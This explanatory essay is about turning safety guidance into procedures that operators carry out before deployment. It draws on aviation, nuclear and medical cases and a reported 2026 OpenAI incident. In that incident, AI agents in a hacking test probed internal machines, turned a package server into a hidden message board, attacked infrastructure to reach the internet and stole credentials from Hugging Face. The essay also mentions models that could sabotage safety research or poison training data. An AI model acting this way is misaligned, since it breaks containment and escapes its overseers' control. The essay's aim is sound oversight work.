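# How safety procedures reach the people who must carry them out before deployment

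## From a published rule to a person who can carry it out

Organisations that run dangerous systems must get their safety rules to the people who will act on them, such as pilots, control-room workers, nurses and on-call engineers. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works, hospitals and armed forces have worked at this for decades, and they try to finish before a new system or changed procedure comes into use. AI developers face the same task, but their systems can do harm while still being built.

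On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that something inside its research network was probing other machines for a way in. Responders traced the probing to a test of hacking ability, in which AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) had turned a server for software packages into a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the break-in that followed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented this, because OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July and the agents then found a different flaw. The advice still raises the question, which applies well beyond OpenAI, of what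 those staff would have needed beforehand to decide well.

### Guidance, doctrine and procedure

*Safety guidance* here means a published statement of what people should do to prevent harm, which nobody has yet assigned to particular people. One example is the rule that a developer should stop work on a model that becomes dangerous before its protections are ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists commitments of this kind among the features that developers' policies share. The rule is sensible, but an engineer who sees an alert can't act on it, because it doesn't specify what counts as dangerous or who should stop the work.

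*Doctrine* is an organisation's authoritative general account of how its people should act, from which it writes specific procedures. The word is mainly military. The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* describes doctrine as officially approved ideas, "what we believe to be true about the best way to do things". *What Is Army Doctrine*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns against treating doctrine's principles as checklists, since they should leave soldiers room for initiative. (Military usage is looser than the usage here, because the official American definition of joint doctrine can also include procedures.) For stopping a dangerous test, the nearest thing to doctrine is OpenAI's aim, set after July, to take "a cautious approach in the face of a new level of model capabilities". A responder could agree with that aim and still have let the June run continue.

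A *procedure* closes the gap by specifying who does what, under what condition, and with what authority. OpenAI's later rule comes close. If an alert pages the safety, security and research teams and they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule includes a condition, a time limit, an action and the people responsible, and it makes doubt a reason to pause. In June the staff apparently considered whether the activity was bad enough to stop. Under the later rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, which would have been hard because they had just confirmed that the probing was real.

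The *operator* is the person who must carry out the procedure, in this case whoever answers the page. *Uptake* means that operators know the procedure, can perform it and do perform it. Uptake is incomplete if a responder knows the 30-minute rule but has never found the stop control, or can halt a run in seconds but habitually gives the researchers another hour.

### The steps in between, and how each one breaks

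Getting from a published rule to a paused run takes seven steps. Someone publishes the rule, and someone turns it into an instruction. The instruction reaches the operators, who learn it and rehearse it. A named person signs off that they are ready, and from then on they follow it. Any step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, and an outsider (a board member, an inspector, a manager from another department) can often find the failure by asking to see evidence.

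Many rules get no further than publication. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United Kingdom, explains in *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018, since updated) that the recipient of a recommendation doesn't have to act on it. The law requires only a reply within 90 days, giving either planned actions with dates or reasons for doing nothing. The AAIB then has 60 days to assess the reply, and it can rate a reply "adequate" before any of the planned work has begun. For recommendations from before 2019, "closed" does not mean that anyone has removed the hazard. For later ones, it means either that the recipient has completed its planned actions or that it planned none and the AAIB has marked the reply inadequate. The records for a recommendation can therefore look in order even if the instructions pilots follow have not changed.

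When nobody has turned a rule into an instruction, an outsider who asks for the procedure gets the policy. In June 2026, OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety and a *Preparedness Framework*, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. It also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which presented the two frameworks together as the description of its practices. Yet by OpenAI's own account, the company was still working out in August which model behaviours require escalation, and its list included unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders had found such coordination on 27 June. This suggests, but does not prove, that they had no written trigger for escalating it.

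If people on different shifts answer the same question differently, or work from different versions of the instruction, the procedure has not reached them properly. When a procedure depends on a senior person's decision, getting information up to that person matters as much as getting the instruction down to staff, and this can fail too. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the message board in late May, and the responders saw it again in June. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response were still unaware of the board on 5 and 6 July, while the company was repairing the server.

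Training produces records whether or not anyone learns from it. Blockport's summary of OpenAI's governance framework, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, lists regular staff training among the security measures, and a yearly set of slides would satisfy that description. It is a sign that training has failed when an operator has a full attendance record but cannot say what would make her stop a run or where she would look it up. A lack of rehearsal is harder to notice. It tends to show up at the first real use, when the stop control turns out to need a permission that nobody granted, or nobody answers the emergency number.

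If sign-off is missing, everyone on launch day assumes someone else has confirmed readiness, and nobody can produce a name, a date or the evidence. The last step, following the procedure, fails in ordinary weeks, and the failures show up in the logs. Under the 30-minute rule, an outsider could count the pages that went more than half an hour without operators either pausing or finding that the alarm was false. A few of these may be legitimate exceptions. If nobody records the times, neither the outsider nor the company can tell whether operators follow the rule.

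### Three failures that look alike

After an accident, a breakdown at almost any of these steps can be reported in the same words, "the operator did not stop it." That phrase covers three different failures that need different fixes.

An operator may fail to carry out a procedure because she never received it. Perhaps nobody wrote it, or it went to a mailing list she was not on. Whoever writes and distributes instructions is responsible for fixing this, and blaming her for inattention achieves nothing. Or she may have read the instruction but not recognised the condition when it appeared on her screen at two in the morning. Practice might help her, but sending the instruction again will not. Or she may have known that the run should stop but lacked the authority or the time to stop it, because she had to reach a director who was on a plane. Retraining would not help in this last case, but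 it is tempting in all three because a training department can do it without anyone senior giving up a power.

Three requests to the operator separate them fairly well: first to show the current instruction, then to carry it out on a test system, and then to name everyone whose permission she would need and say how long it would take to get.

Nobody outside OpenAI can make those requests of the staff who gave advice on 27 June, and the published account gives their advice but not their reasons. There is some evidence for each reading. The company was still developing escalation triggers in August, which suggests that a procedure was missing. Staff may also have lacked the ability to recognise the behaviour. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams, including alignment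 researchers, who try to get models to pursue the aims their developers intend. A security responder on weekend duty might have mistaken agents organising themselves for a noisy test, while an alignment researcher would have recognised the behaviour.

In OpenAI's report the staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) they "determined" it. Only the second verb implies that the staff had the authority to decide, since someone who advises leaves the decision to another person. OpenAI's list of repairs includes clarifying who may decide to pause or terminate activity, which suggests that not everyone knew in June. The staff may also have faced informal pressure. California's attorney general, who has sued the company, alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's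 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. People in such a culture may have authority on paper but feel unable to use it, though a lawsuit's allegation is weak evidence about a single decision made on a Saturday.

Another, simpler possibility is that the staff had the instruction, the skill and the authority, and either misjudged the case or judged it reasonably on what they could see. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

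Lack of time is the easiest of these failures to check in advance, by comparing how long an incident takes with how long the response takes. On 11 July an agent uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Within three minutes a Hugging Face server had disclosed its internal configuration, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, working credentials were on the agents' message board. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and allows the paged teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a response that used both limits in full would take an hour. The technical shutdown is much faster. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have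 paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which would have left enough time for an hour-long response. Without that warning, even a perfectly trained responder who followed the rule could have been too late.

### Why deployment is the deadline, and why it can come early

*Deployment* means putting a system into use, and it is the usual deadline for all seven steps. An operator who is not ready may cause an injury once the system is in use, whereas before then she would only cause a delay. Holding work back is also less disruptive before deployment, because no customer depends on the system yet. The whole organisation knows the date, so people can plan backwards from it.

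The deadline works as long as the danger to outsiders begins at about the same time as use, as it does for many products. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical carmaker that lets its employees race overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where any damage stays inside. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, instead compares AI to a new aeroplane that crashes on people on the ground during a test flight. An AI model goes through several stages before release, and at each one it can reach other people's computers if containment fails.

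A *training run* is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs better. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the run makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks now often involve real tools, so the model acts on real machines before it is finished. On 8 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet by attacking the package server, and failed. On 20 September, another model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

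An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers may switch off protections during an evaluation to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI, for example, ran its hacking test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked the infrastructure around it during this test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions in place. Although the figure is OpenAI's own, it casts doubt on scheduling operator training for the release date on the assumption that the risk starts then.

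*Internal deployment* is use by the developer's own staff, and *external deployment* is release to others. Several researchers reserve the first term for systems available only inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged tasks inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Their definition is the better guide to who needs a procedure, because a model that writes the company's training code has the same access whether or not the public can use it. They note that a misaligned or compromised model in that position could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. Staff can also connect such a model to the internet,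 their messaging system and code repositories, which it normally couldn't reach in a contained test.

The main protection changes from stage to stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes relying on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and on defences against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. The operators also change, so the engineer who watches a training run and the employee who supervises an internal coding agent need different instructions by different dates.

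OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches the High level. For a model that reaches Critical, the level above, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. These are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.

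An earlier deadline is also less precise. The developer knows the release date in advance, but a model can cross a capability threshold partway through a training run without anyone knowing until the next evaluation. By then the people on call are already working with the more dangerous model. They need the instruction, practice and authority before the run begins, even if the model turns out not to reach the threshold.

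## How long uptake takes, and how to plan back from the launch date

An organisation that wants its on-call staff ready before a training run or a launch has to know how long it takes to prepare them. The best-known figure for such delays comes from medicine, where people commonly say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure is less well supported than its fame suggests, and it doesn't help someone with a launch in two weeks. Breaking it down is still useful, because most of those years are spent on steps that a single organisation instructing its own staff doesn't have to take.

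*Uptake lag* is the time from the publication of guidance to a stated level of uptake. Its length depends on which publication and which level researchers choose, and they have made different choices for both.

### Where the 17 years come from

The figure goes back to 2000, when Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, calculated the rate of spread for nine medical procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and foot care for people with diabetes. For each one, they divided the latest reported rate of use by the number of years since the landmark clinical trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. They assumed that use started at zero when the trial was published, so reaching 50% would take 15.6 years (50 ÷ 3.2).

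They then split the 15.6 years into two stages. Earlier studies suggested that a finding takes at least 6.3 years to reach review articles and textbooks, and Balas and Boren assigned the remaining 9.3 years to getting it from there to patients. The 17-year total also includes the year or so between submitting the paper to a journal and its publication.

The average combines very different cases. Cholesterol screening had reached 65% use about 11 years after its 1984 trial. At that rate, it would take about eight and a half years to reach 50%. Clot-dissolving drugs had reached only 20% about 18 years after their trial, and would take 45 years to reach 50% at that rate.

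In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and objected to totals built this way. Researchers had measured one stage in one specialty at one time, then added figures for other stages from elsewhere, so any poor estimate carried through to the total. Only one of the studies measured the delay until use in practice, while the others stopped at a guideline, a marketing approval or a much-cited article. Morris and colleagues also noticed that Balas and Boren had used the low end of a 6-to-13-year estimate for one stage, and calculated that the high end would bring the total to 23 years.

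That last correction probably goes too far. Balas and Boren estimated the 15.6 years directly and got the 9.3 years by subtraction, so if findings took longer to reach the textbooks, the second stage would be shorter and the total would stay the same. The objection to averages is stronger, since a planner who hears only "17 years" can't tell whether to expect 8 years or 45.

Two other teams also arrived at 17 years, but their agreement may not confirm the figure. *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that the three teams measured different, partly overlapping stretches of the process. Morris and colleagues suggest that one reason the answers might still agree is that citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag researchers can measure.

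Researchers still cite the number despite these objections. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, and found that 77 did so for the 17-year gap.

### Newer estimates

*Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) appears to give the newest estimate that runs all the way to use in practice. For five cancer control practices, it counts the years from the landmark study to 50% uptake. The lags ranged from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography, with an average of 15. Khan and colleagues call this a marginal improvement on 17 years. But they counted from publication, and the figure from publication in Balas and Boren's paper is 15.6 years, so there may have been no improvement.

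The lag in their data also depends heavily on the starting date. They count mammography from a trial report of 1971, whereas Balas and Boren count it from a report of 1982. Use passed 50% in 1992, so the lag is either 21 years or 10. Uptake also sped up over time. It took 16 years to reach 30%, in 1987, and then gained another 20 points in five years. The figure for advice to quit smoking is an upper limit, because the first survey, in 1992, already found 51%. All five practices eventually reached 50%, and the average could not have included one that never did, because it would have had no lag to measure.

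The time from guideline to 50% uptake is more useful for planning a changed procedure, and it ranged from minus 4 to 12 years. The negative figure is for advice to quit smoking, which doctors were already giving to most smokers four years before the first guideline told them to. Colorectal cancer screening took the full 12 years, although its guideline came only three years after the landmark study. Khan and colleagues attributed the slow uptake to insurance coverage, the availability of tests and providers, and patients' knowledge of the screening schedules. Issuing the guideline sooner would not have fixed any of these problems. The study left out cancer treatments partly because their guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to track uptake, and AI developers may face the same difficulty.

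Some stages may have sped up. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 new interventions that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Where the evidence came from a large late-stage trial, the average wait from publication to recommendation was 1.7 years. Doctors may take much longer to follow the recommendations, though. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) write in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach* that nobody knows whether the 17-year estimate still holds. They plan a new measurement, starting with 159 articles on trials of anaemia drugs in kidney disease, but it too will cover only the time until results reach a guideline.

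A short lag isn't always good. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Slow adoption can also be deliberate. Interviews in *Surgical implementation gap*, on surgery in England, suggest that surgeons and committees who did not follow a trial had usually considered it and had plausible reasons. Operators who aren't following a safety procedure may have reasons too, so somebody should find out whether they have missed it or have found something wrong with it.

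### Airline crews and well cement

The dates are clearer for airlines. *Crew resource management* is training in how a flight crew communicates, shares decisions and uses everyone's information, including a junior officer's doubts about the captain's actions. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) trace interest in it to a 1979 workshop that NASA held with the industry. United Airlines launched a programme in 1981. According to Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, United's programme borrowed heavily from management courses, with psychological tests and games that had nothing to do with flying, and pilots dismissed it as charm school. NASA and the U.S. Air Force held a second workshop in 1986, and courses became more specific to aviation. By the end of the 1980s, many airlines and air forces had programmes.

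The American requirement came later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published the rule on 20 December 1995 in *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995). Under the Federal Aviation Regulations' *Sec. 121.404 — Compliance dates* (1996), an airline could not use anyone as a flight crew member after 19 March 1998 unless that person had completed approved initial training. The deadline for flight attendants and dispatchers was a year later. In May 2009 the FAA proposed extending the requirement to smaller commercial operators, and it later did so (FAA, 2011). The FAA said the purpose was to make its existing guidance from 2004 and 2005 binding.

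The rule came 16 years after the first workshop, and the deadline for flight crews came 27 months after the rule. Comparing the two periods somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because many pilots had already taken a course by 1995 and the early years were partly spent finding out what was worth teaching. A mandate in 1981 would have made the early "charm school" courses compulsory. That is a weaker excuse for the delay with smaller operators, for whom the training became compulsory only in 2011, years after its content had been settled.

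In oil well cementing, the delay came before there was a standard to follow. Drillers pump cement around the steel pipe in a well to stop oil and gas from escaping up the outside. According to the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, took more than a decade to develop and issue an updated standard for this work. It came out just after the 2010 Macondo blowout, an offshore explosion and spill that drew public attention to well cement. After the decade spent writing and agreeing on the document, crews would still have had to learn it and change how they worked.

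### What separates years from weeks

In all these cases, many independent hospitals, airlines or drilling companies each had to hear of the recommendation, believe it, pay for it and fit it around their other work, and for most of the period they could decline. Making a recommendation mandatory helps, but organisations that expect a mandate may wait for it. *Reluctance among operators to implement voluntary proactive safety mitigations*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, describes this among aircraft operators. A manufacturer can publish a service bulletin recommending a fix, and the regulator may later issue a binding directive that differs slightly. An operator that acted on the bulletin could then be out of compliance, so its safest course legally is to wait for the directive before changing the aircraft.

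An employer changing one instruction for its own staff has much less to do. It has already decided on the change, knows who the operators are, pays for their time, and can set an *effective date*, the day from which they must follow the new procedure. The remaining work is writing, teaching, practising and checking, all of which can be scheduled, so a timescale of weeks is plausible. None of the studies above timed such a case, so this estimate rests more on arithmetic than on measurement, and a planner should compare it with how long the last changed procedure took.

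Uptake takes years rather than weeks when it depends on conditions outside the training. The procedure may need a stop control that another department has to build, or a contractor's staff may have to follow it without reporting to the company that wrote it. Executives may also still be arguing about whether to have the rule at all. A training schedule doesn't account for these problems, and they have to be settled before the schedule can be relied on.

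### Counting back from the launch

For a single organisation, the time needed is a sum:

time needed = writing + preparing the training + (operators ÷ operators trained per day) + drill + sign-off

Suppose a company has 240 operators and a launch in 14 working days. It needs three days to write the procedure and five to prepare the training. Its trainers can teach 24 people a day, so training everyone takes ten days. The drill, in which operators rehearse the procedure while someone measures how they do, takes two days. Sign-off, in which a named person records that the conditions for launch have been met, takes another two. The total is 3 + 5 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 22 working days, so the company is eight days short.

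Adding trainers, the usual reaction, shortens only the training itself. Doubling them cuts it from ten days to five and the total to 17, which is still three days late. The other steps still take 12 days, which leaves two for training. Training everyone in two days would mean 120 people a day, five times the present rate. With its present trainers, the company could train 48 people in that time, a fifth of its operators.

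Some steps can also overlap. The first groups can start drilling while later groups are still in class, and the trainers can prepare from a draft. This saves a few days, but if the first drill shows that the instruction is wrong, everyone trained so far will have learned the wrong version.

When a procedure is written in a hurry, trainers and operators later have to settle whatever the writer left vague, each in their own way. The writing time is still tempting to cut, because writing comes first and nobody outside sees it. *Overcoming Obstacles to Implementing SMS* (Lappalainen, 2017) describes a similar case in shipping. The international code for managing safety on ships followed a series of serious accidents, above all that of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987. Critics cited in the paper say the code was written hastily and in loose general terms, and that companies had trouble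 putting it into practice for years afterwards. People Lappalainen interviewed for an earlier study still wanted guidance on how to do it. A code for the world's shipping is much bigger than one company's instruction, but vague writing causes the same problem in both.

The estimates may be too low. If the writing takes six days and the trainers manage only 16 people a day, the total rises from 22 working days to 30. Some operators will be on leave, work nights or fail the drill, so training the last tenth of them usually takes more than a tenth of the time. Working days are also easy to confuse with calendar days, and 22 working days is more than four weeks.

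### Four ways out when there isn't enough time

The company in the example can delay the launch by eight working days, which is the most straightforward option when the danger begins with the launch. Delay helps much less when an AI model is already being trained or used internally, because the developer would have to stop the training run or the internal use. It also helps only if the company frees staff to attend their safety training and the training takes place during the extra days.

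A narrower launch reduces the number of operators who have to be ready. The company might open at one site, or to a small group of customers, so that 48 operators can do all the work. Forty-eight people need two days of training, which brings the total down to exactly 14. The weak point is the expansion, because if the wider launch already has a date, the pressure returns a week or two later, when it gets less attention. The company would do better to tie each expansion to the number of people trained.

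Or it can launch in full and roster only trained people. The airline rule worked this way, barring airlines from using pilots who hadn't taken the course rather than requiring a certain share of pilots to take it. Forty-eight trained operators can fill nine teams of five with three people to spare, which may be enough to cover every shift. But they then do all the work, including nights and holidays, until their colleagues are trained. The roster also has to hold when somebody calls in sick at midnight and the supervisor is looking for whoever can get there soonest. It helps if the scheduling software blocks untrained people, and if the supervisor knows in advance what to shut down when no trained person is available.

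The last option is to launch on time with an interim restriction. The company can keep the dangerous function switched off in software, or give operators a cruder rule, such as stopping the system on any alert and phoning a named expert. Switching the function off is better where possible, because operators have nothing to learn. All 240 operators would have to learn the cruder rule, although ten minutes at the start of a shift may be enough. Either restriction makes the system less useful every day it is in place. The cruder rule will stop the system for false alarms, and people will press to relax it before the training is finished. A restriction with no written condition for ending it tends either to lapse unnoticed or to become permanent.

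These options combine well. With 14 days to go, the company could launch to a few customers, staff the launch with the 48 trained people and leave the riskiest function off. It shouldn't launch in full with a fifth of its operators trained and call the remaining training a follow-up action.

### Why 90% trained is worse than it sounds

*Coverage* is the share of operators bound by a procedure who have been trained in its current version. Managers like to report it as a single number, but a figure like 90% can make training seem closer to finished than it is. Operators often work in teams, and a procedure may need everyone on the team to do their part, so one untrained operator can leave the whole team unable to carry it out.

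If a team of five is filled at random from a workforce with 90% training coverage, the chance that all five are trained is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. About two teams in five therefore have at least one person who doesn't know the procedure. With one team per shift and three shifts a day, that is eight or nine shifts a week. At 98% coverage, the chance that all five are trained rises to about 90%, and raising it to 95% requires about 99% coverage. Among 240 operators, 90% coverage leaves 24 people untrained, and 99% leaves about two.

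This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the chance that one team member has been trained is the same whether or not the others have been. Real rosters break this assumption because people usually train with the colleagues they work with, and those who miss a course often miss it for the same reason, such as working nights that week.

Suppose the 240 operators work in 48 fixed teams of five, and 24 operators are untrained, so coverage is 90%. If each untrained operator is on a different team, only half of the teams are fully trained. If they are grouped together, they fill four teams and most of a fifth, leaving 43 of the 48 teams, or 90%, fully trained.

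The second arrangement is better for a procedure that needs all five people, but much worse for one that needs only one person who knows when to press stop. Every team has four people who know when the untrained operators are spread out, but four teams have nobody when they are bunched together. If those four teams share the night shift, the company has no working procedure at night. Under random mixing, a team would have a one-in-100,000 chance of having nobody trained.

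A scheduler can also break the assumption on purpose by putting only trained people on the teams. Every team is then fully trained, even when coverage across the company is 20%, as long as there are enough trained people to fill the posts. An outsider judging whether a company is ready should therefore ask for coverage by shift and by team for the week after launch, rather than the company-wide percentage. Even those figures measure training rather than uptake, since a surgical team can attend a course on a checklist and still tick the boxes without doing the checks.

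### When the next model arrives before the training is finished

All of this assumes that people have time to learn the procedure before it changes. Coverage counts only training in the current version, so it falls towards zero when the procedure changes, and AI developers change their systems often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the system card (a model's safety document) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported Claude Opus 5's scores on its reasoning tests on 24 July. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. If those are the release dates, the gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days, and these were not Anthropic's only models in the period.

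Suppose each release had brought a changed procedure to the invented company with the 22-day schedule, and its staff worked through weekends. To be ready on 22 September, the company would have had to start writing on 31 August, the day before the previous model came out. On a five-day week it would have had to start in the third week of August, and earlier still for staff who work with the model before its release. Trainers could probably keep up, since they would be teaching for ten days in every 21. Writing the procedure would be harder, because whoever drafts it has to know what the new model can do and how it tends to misbehave, and the developer may only learn that from tests in the last weeks before release.

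Not every release needs a new procedure, and a company can reduce the number that do. An instruction tied to a condition, such as a model probing machines outside its test, carries over to the next model unchanged. A contact list or a threshold can change without a full course. Suppose such a change takes a day to write and a day to prepare, the trainers can brief 120 people a day because each briefing is short, and the drill and sign-off take a day each. The total is then 1 + 1 + 240/120 + 1 + 1 = 6 days, which fits into even the shortest of those gaps. Companies will be tempted to call every change small. They can test whether one is by giving a few operators the old training, showing them a case that falls under the new rule, and seeing whether they do the right thing.

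## Writing the instruction and getting it to the people it binds

Whoever drafts a procedure has to decide details that a policy can leave open, such as which engineer stops the run and how long she may take to decide. These decisions are uncomfortable because they give power to some people and take it from others, and a draft that avoids them gets through review more easily.

### The parts of an instruction

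A usable instruction has six parts. The *trigger* is the condition that sets it off, preferably one the operator can see from where she works. The *action* is what she then does. The *role* is the post responsible, which is better than a person's name because people are sometimes away. The instruction also specifies whether she needs anyone's permission (*authority*), how long she has (*time limit*), and *what it replaces*, so that nobody follows the old version as well.

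Suppose an AI company has a policy that reads "Staff should escalate concerning behaviour promptly." Nobody could object to it, but an on-call engineer can't act on it. A version she could use might read:

> If a model in a test or training run contacts any machine that is not on the run's approved list, the on-call security engineer pauses the run within ten minutes of the alert. She uses the stop control on the run's status page and needs nobody's permission. If she has not acknowledged the alert after five minutes, the deputy on call pauses the run instead. Whoever pauses it then phones the duty safety manager, who alone may restart it. Anyone unsure whether a machine is on the list should assume it is not. From 06:00 on Monday 2 November, this replaces section 4 of the incident guide, which required engineers to consult the research lead before stopping a run.

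Most of the instruction's extra length comes from decisions on disputed points. For example, the research lead has lost a veto, and someone senior has to agree to that before the instruction is published. While writing the instruction, the company may also find that it has no approved list, or that the on-call engineer's account can't operate the stop control.

The trigger also needs a trial. The writer can run it against last month's logs and count how often it would have gone off. If it would have paused ten runs a week for half an hour each, the researchers will lose five hours a week, and the writer should tell them so before the rule takes effect.

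A precise trigger can also be too narrow. This one would have caught the probing that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June but missed the agents' message board, because the board sat on a package server that the agents were allowed to use. The company could add a second trigger for messages between agents, but no list will cover everything a new model might do. So the engineer also needs permission to pause a run on her own judgement, and some confidence that nobody will punish her for a false alarm.

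Pilbeam and Karanikas (2022), in *Designing safety interventions for specific contexts*, found that organisations often borrow safety measures without adjusting them. In their example, airline crews use a checklist to guide the conversation between two pilots at departure and descent. On ships, according to one interviewee, an officer working alone fills one in to record that the tasks were done before sailing. An AI company that gave a cockpit checklist to an engineer working alone would leave out the second person who makes it useful.

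### Three Mile Island

Before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, engineers had drafted an instruction that might have prevented it, but their company had not sent it out.

The Three Mile Island reactor, made by Babcock & Wilcox, kept its cooling water under high pressure so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam at the top and water below, held the pressure steady, and a relief valve opened if the pressure rose too far. If the valve stuck open, water escaped and the pressure fell. Water elsewhere in the system then began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The tank's water-level gauge could therefore read high while the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned to fear a full pressurizer, which they called "going solid", because a system without a cushion of steam can't absorb a jump in pressure. When the gauge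 rose, they wanted to cut back the emergency pumps just when the core needed the water.

This happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker. The valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The event had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9% power and operators closed a backup valve, called the block valve, after about 20 minutes.

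In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo that the company give operators clearer guidance. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done what their training taught them. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo. He warned it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. He proposed telling operators that they could cut the pumps back only when their instruments showed specified readings.

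The memo then went to the staff who dealt with customers, and they worried that the new rule might lead operators to fill the system completely with water. In August 1978 they put the question to another department, which had not settled it by March 1979. Although nobody had rejected the instruction, it was not anyone's job to issue it by a given date.

Other warnings stalled too. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, according to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent his own analysis to both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox. Neither alerted the plants. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the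 company had not told its other customers.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the reactor's cooling system would fill completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone.

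The Commission also blamed poor training, a confusing control room and a regulator that had concentrated on larger leaks. The missing instruction was still an important cause, because Dunn's rule did not require operators to work out what was wrong. The plant already had an emergency procedure for a stuck-open valve, but the operators didn't know the valve was stuck open. Dunn's rule was based on pressure and temperature, so it would have applied anyway. But the operators had been trained to fear a full pressurizer, and a written instruction might not have overcome that fear without practice.

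Hindsight makes the memos look more obvious than they were. The Commission was searching for warnings of this particular accident, and engineers at a large company write many memos about dangers that never come about. A company can't act on all of them, but it can give each proposed instruction an owner, who must either issue it by a set date or explain in writing why not. Recipients of British air accident recommendations have a similar duty.

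### Time between issue and effect

Operators also need time between seeing an instruction and being bound by it. An organisation gives them that time by setting the effective date later than the *issue date*, which is the day it publishes the change.

Aviation schedules changes on a fixed calendar called AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control), under rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Planned changes to things like routes, radio beacons and landing procedures take effect only on certain Thursdays, which are 28 days apart and the same worldwide. National authorities must send out the details at least 42 days ahead so that they reach users at least 28 days ahead, and the recommended notice for major changes is 56 days. For changes that take effect on 29 October 2026, authorities must send the details by 17 September so that they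 arrive by 1 October. Airlines use the time to update charts and cockpit databases, so that pilots and controllers work from the same information.

RSSB, the safety and standards body for Britain's railways, divides the national rule book into modules and handbooks so that a driver and a track worker each get the parts they need. Each cover gives an issue date and the date the document comes into force, usually about three months later. Managers brief their staff between the two dates, while the old rules still apply. A driver who adopts a new rule early may cause an accident, because the signaller will still be following the old one.

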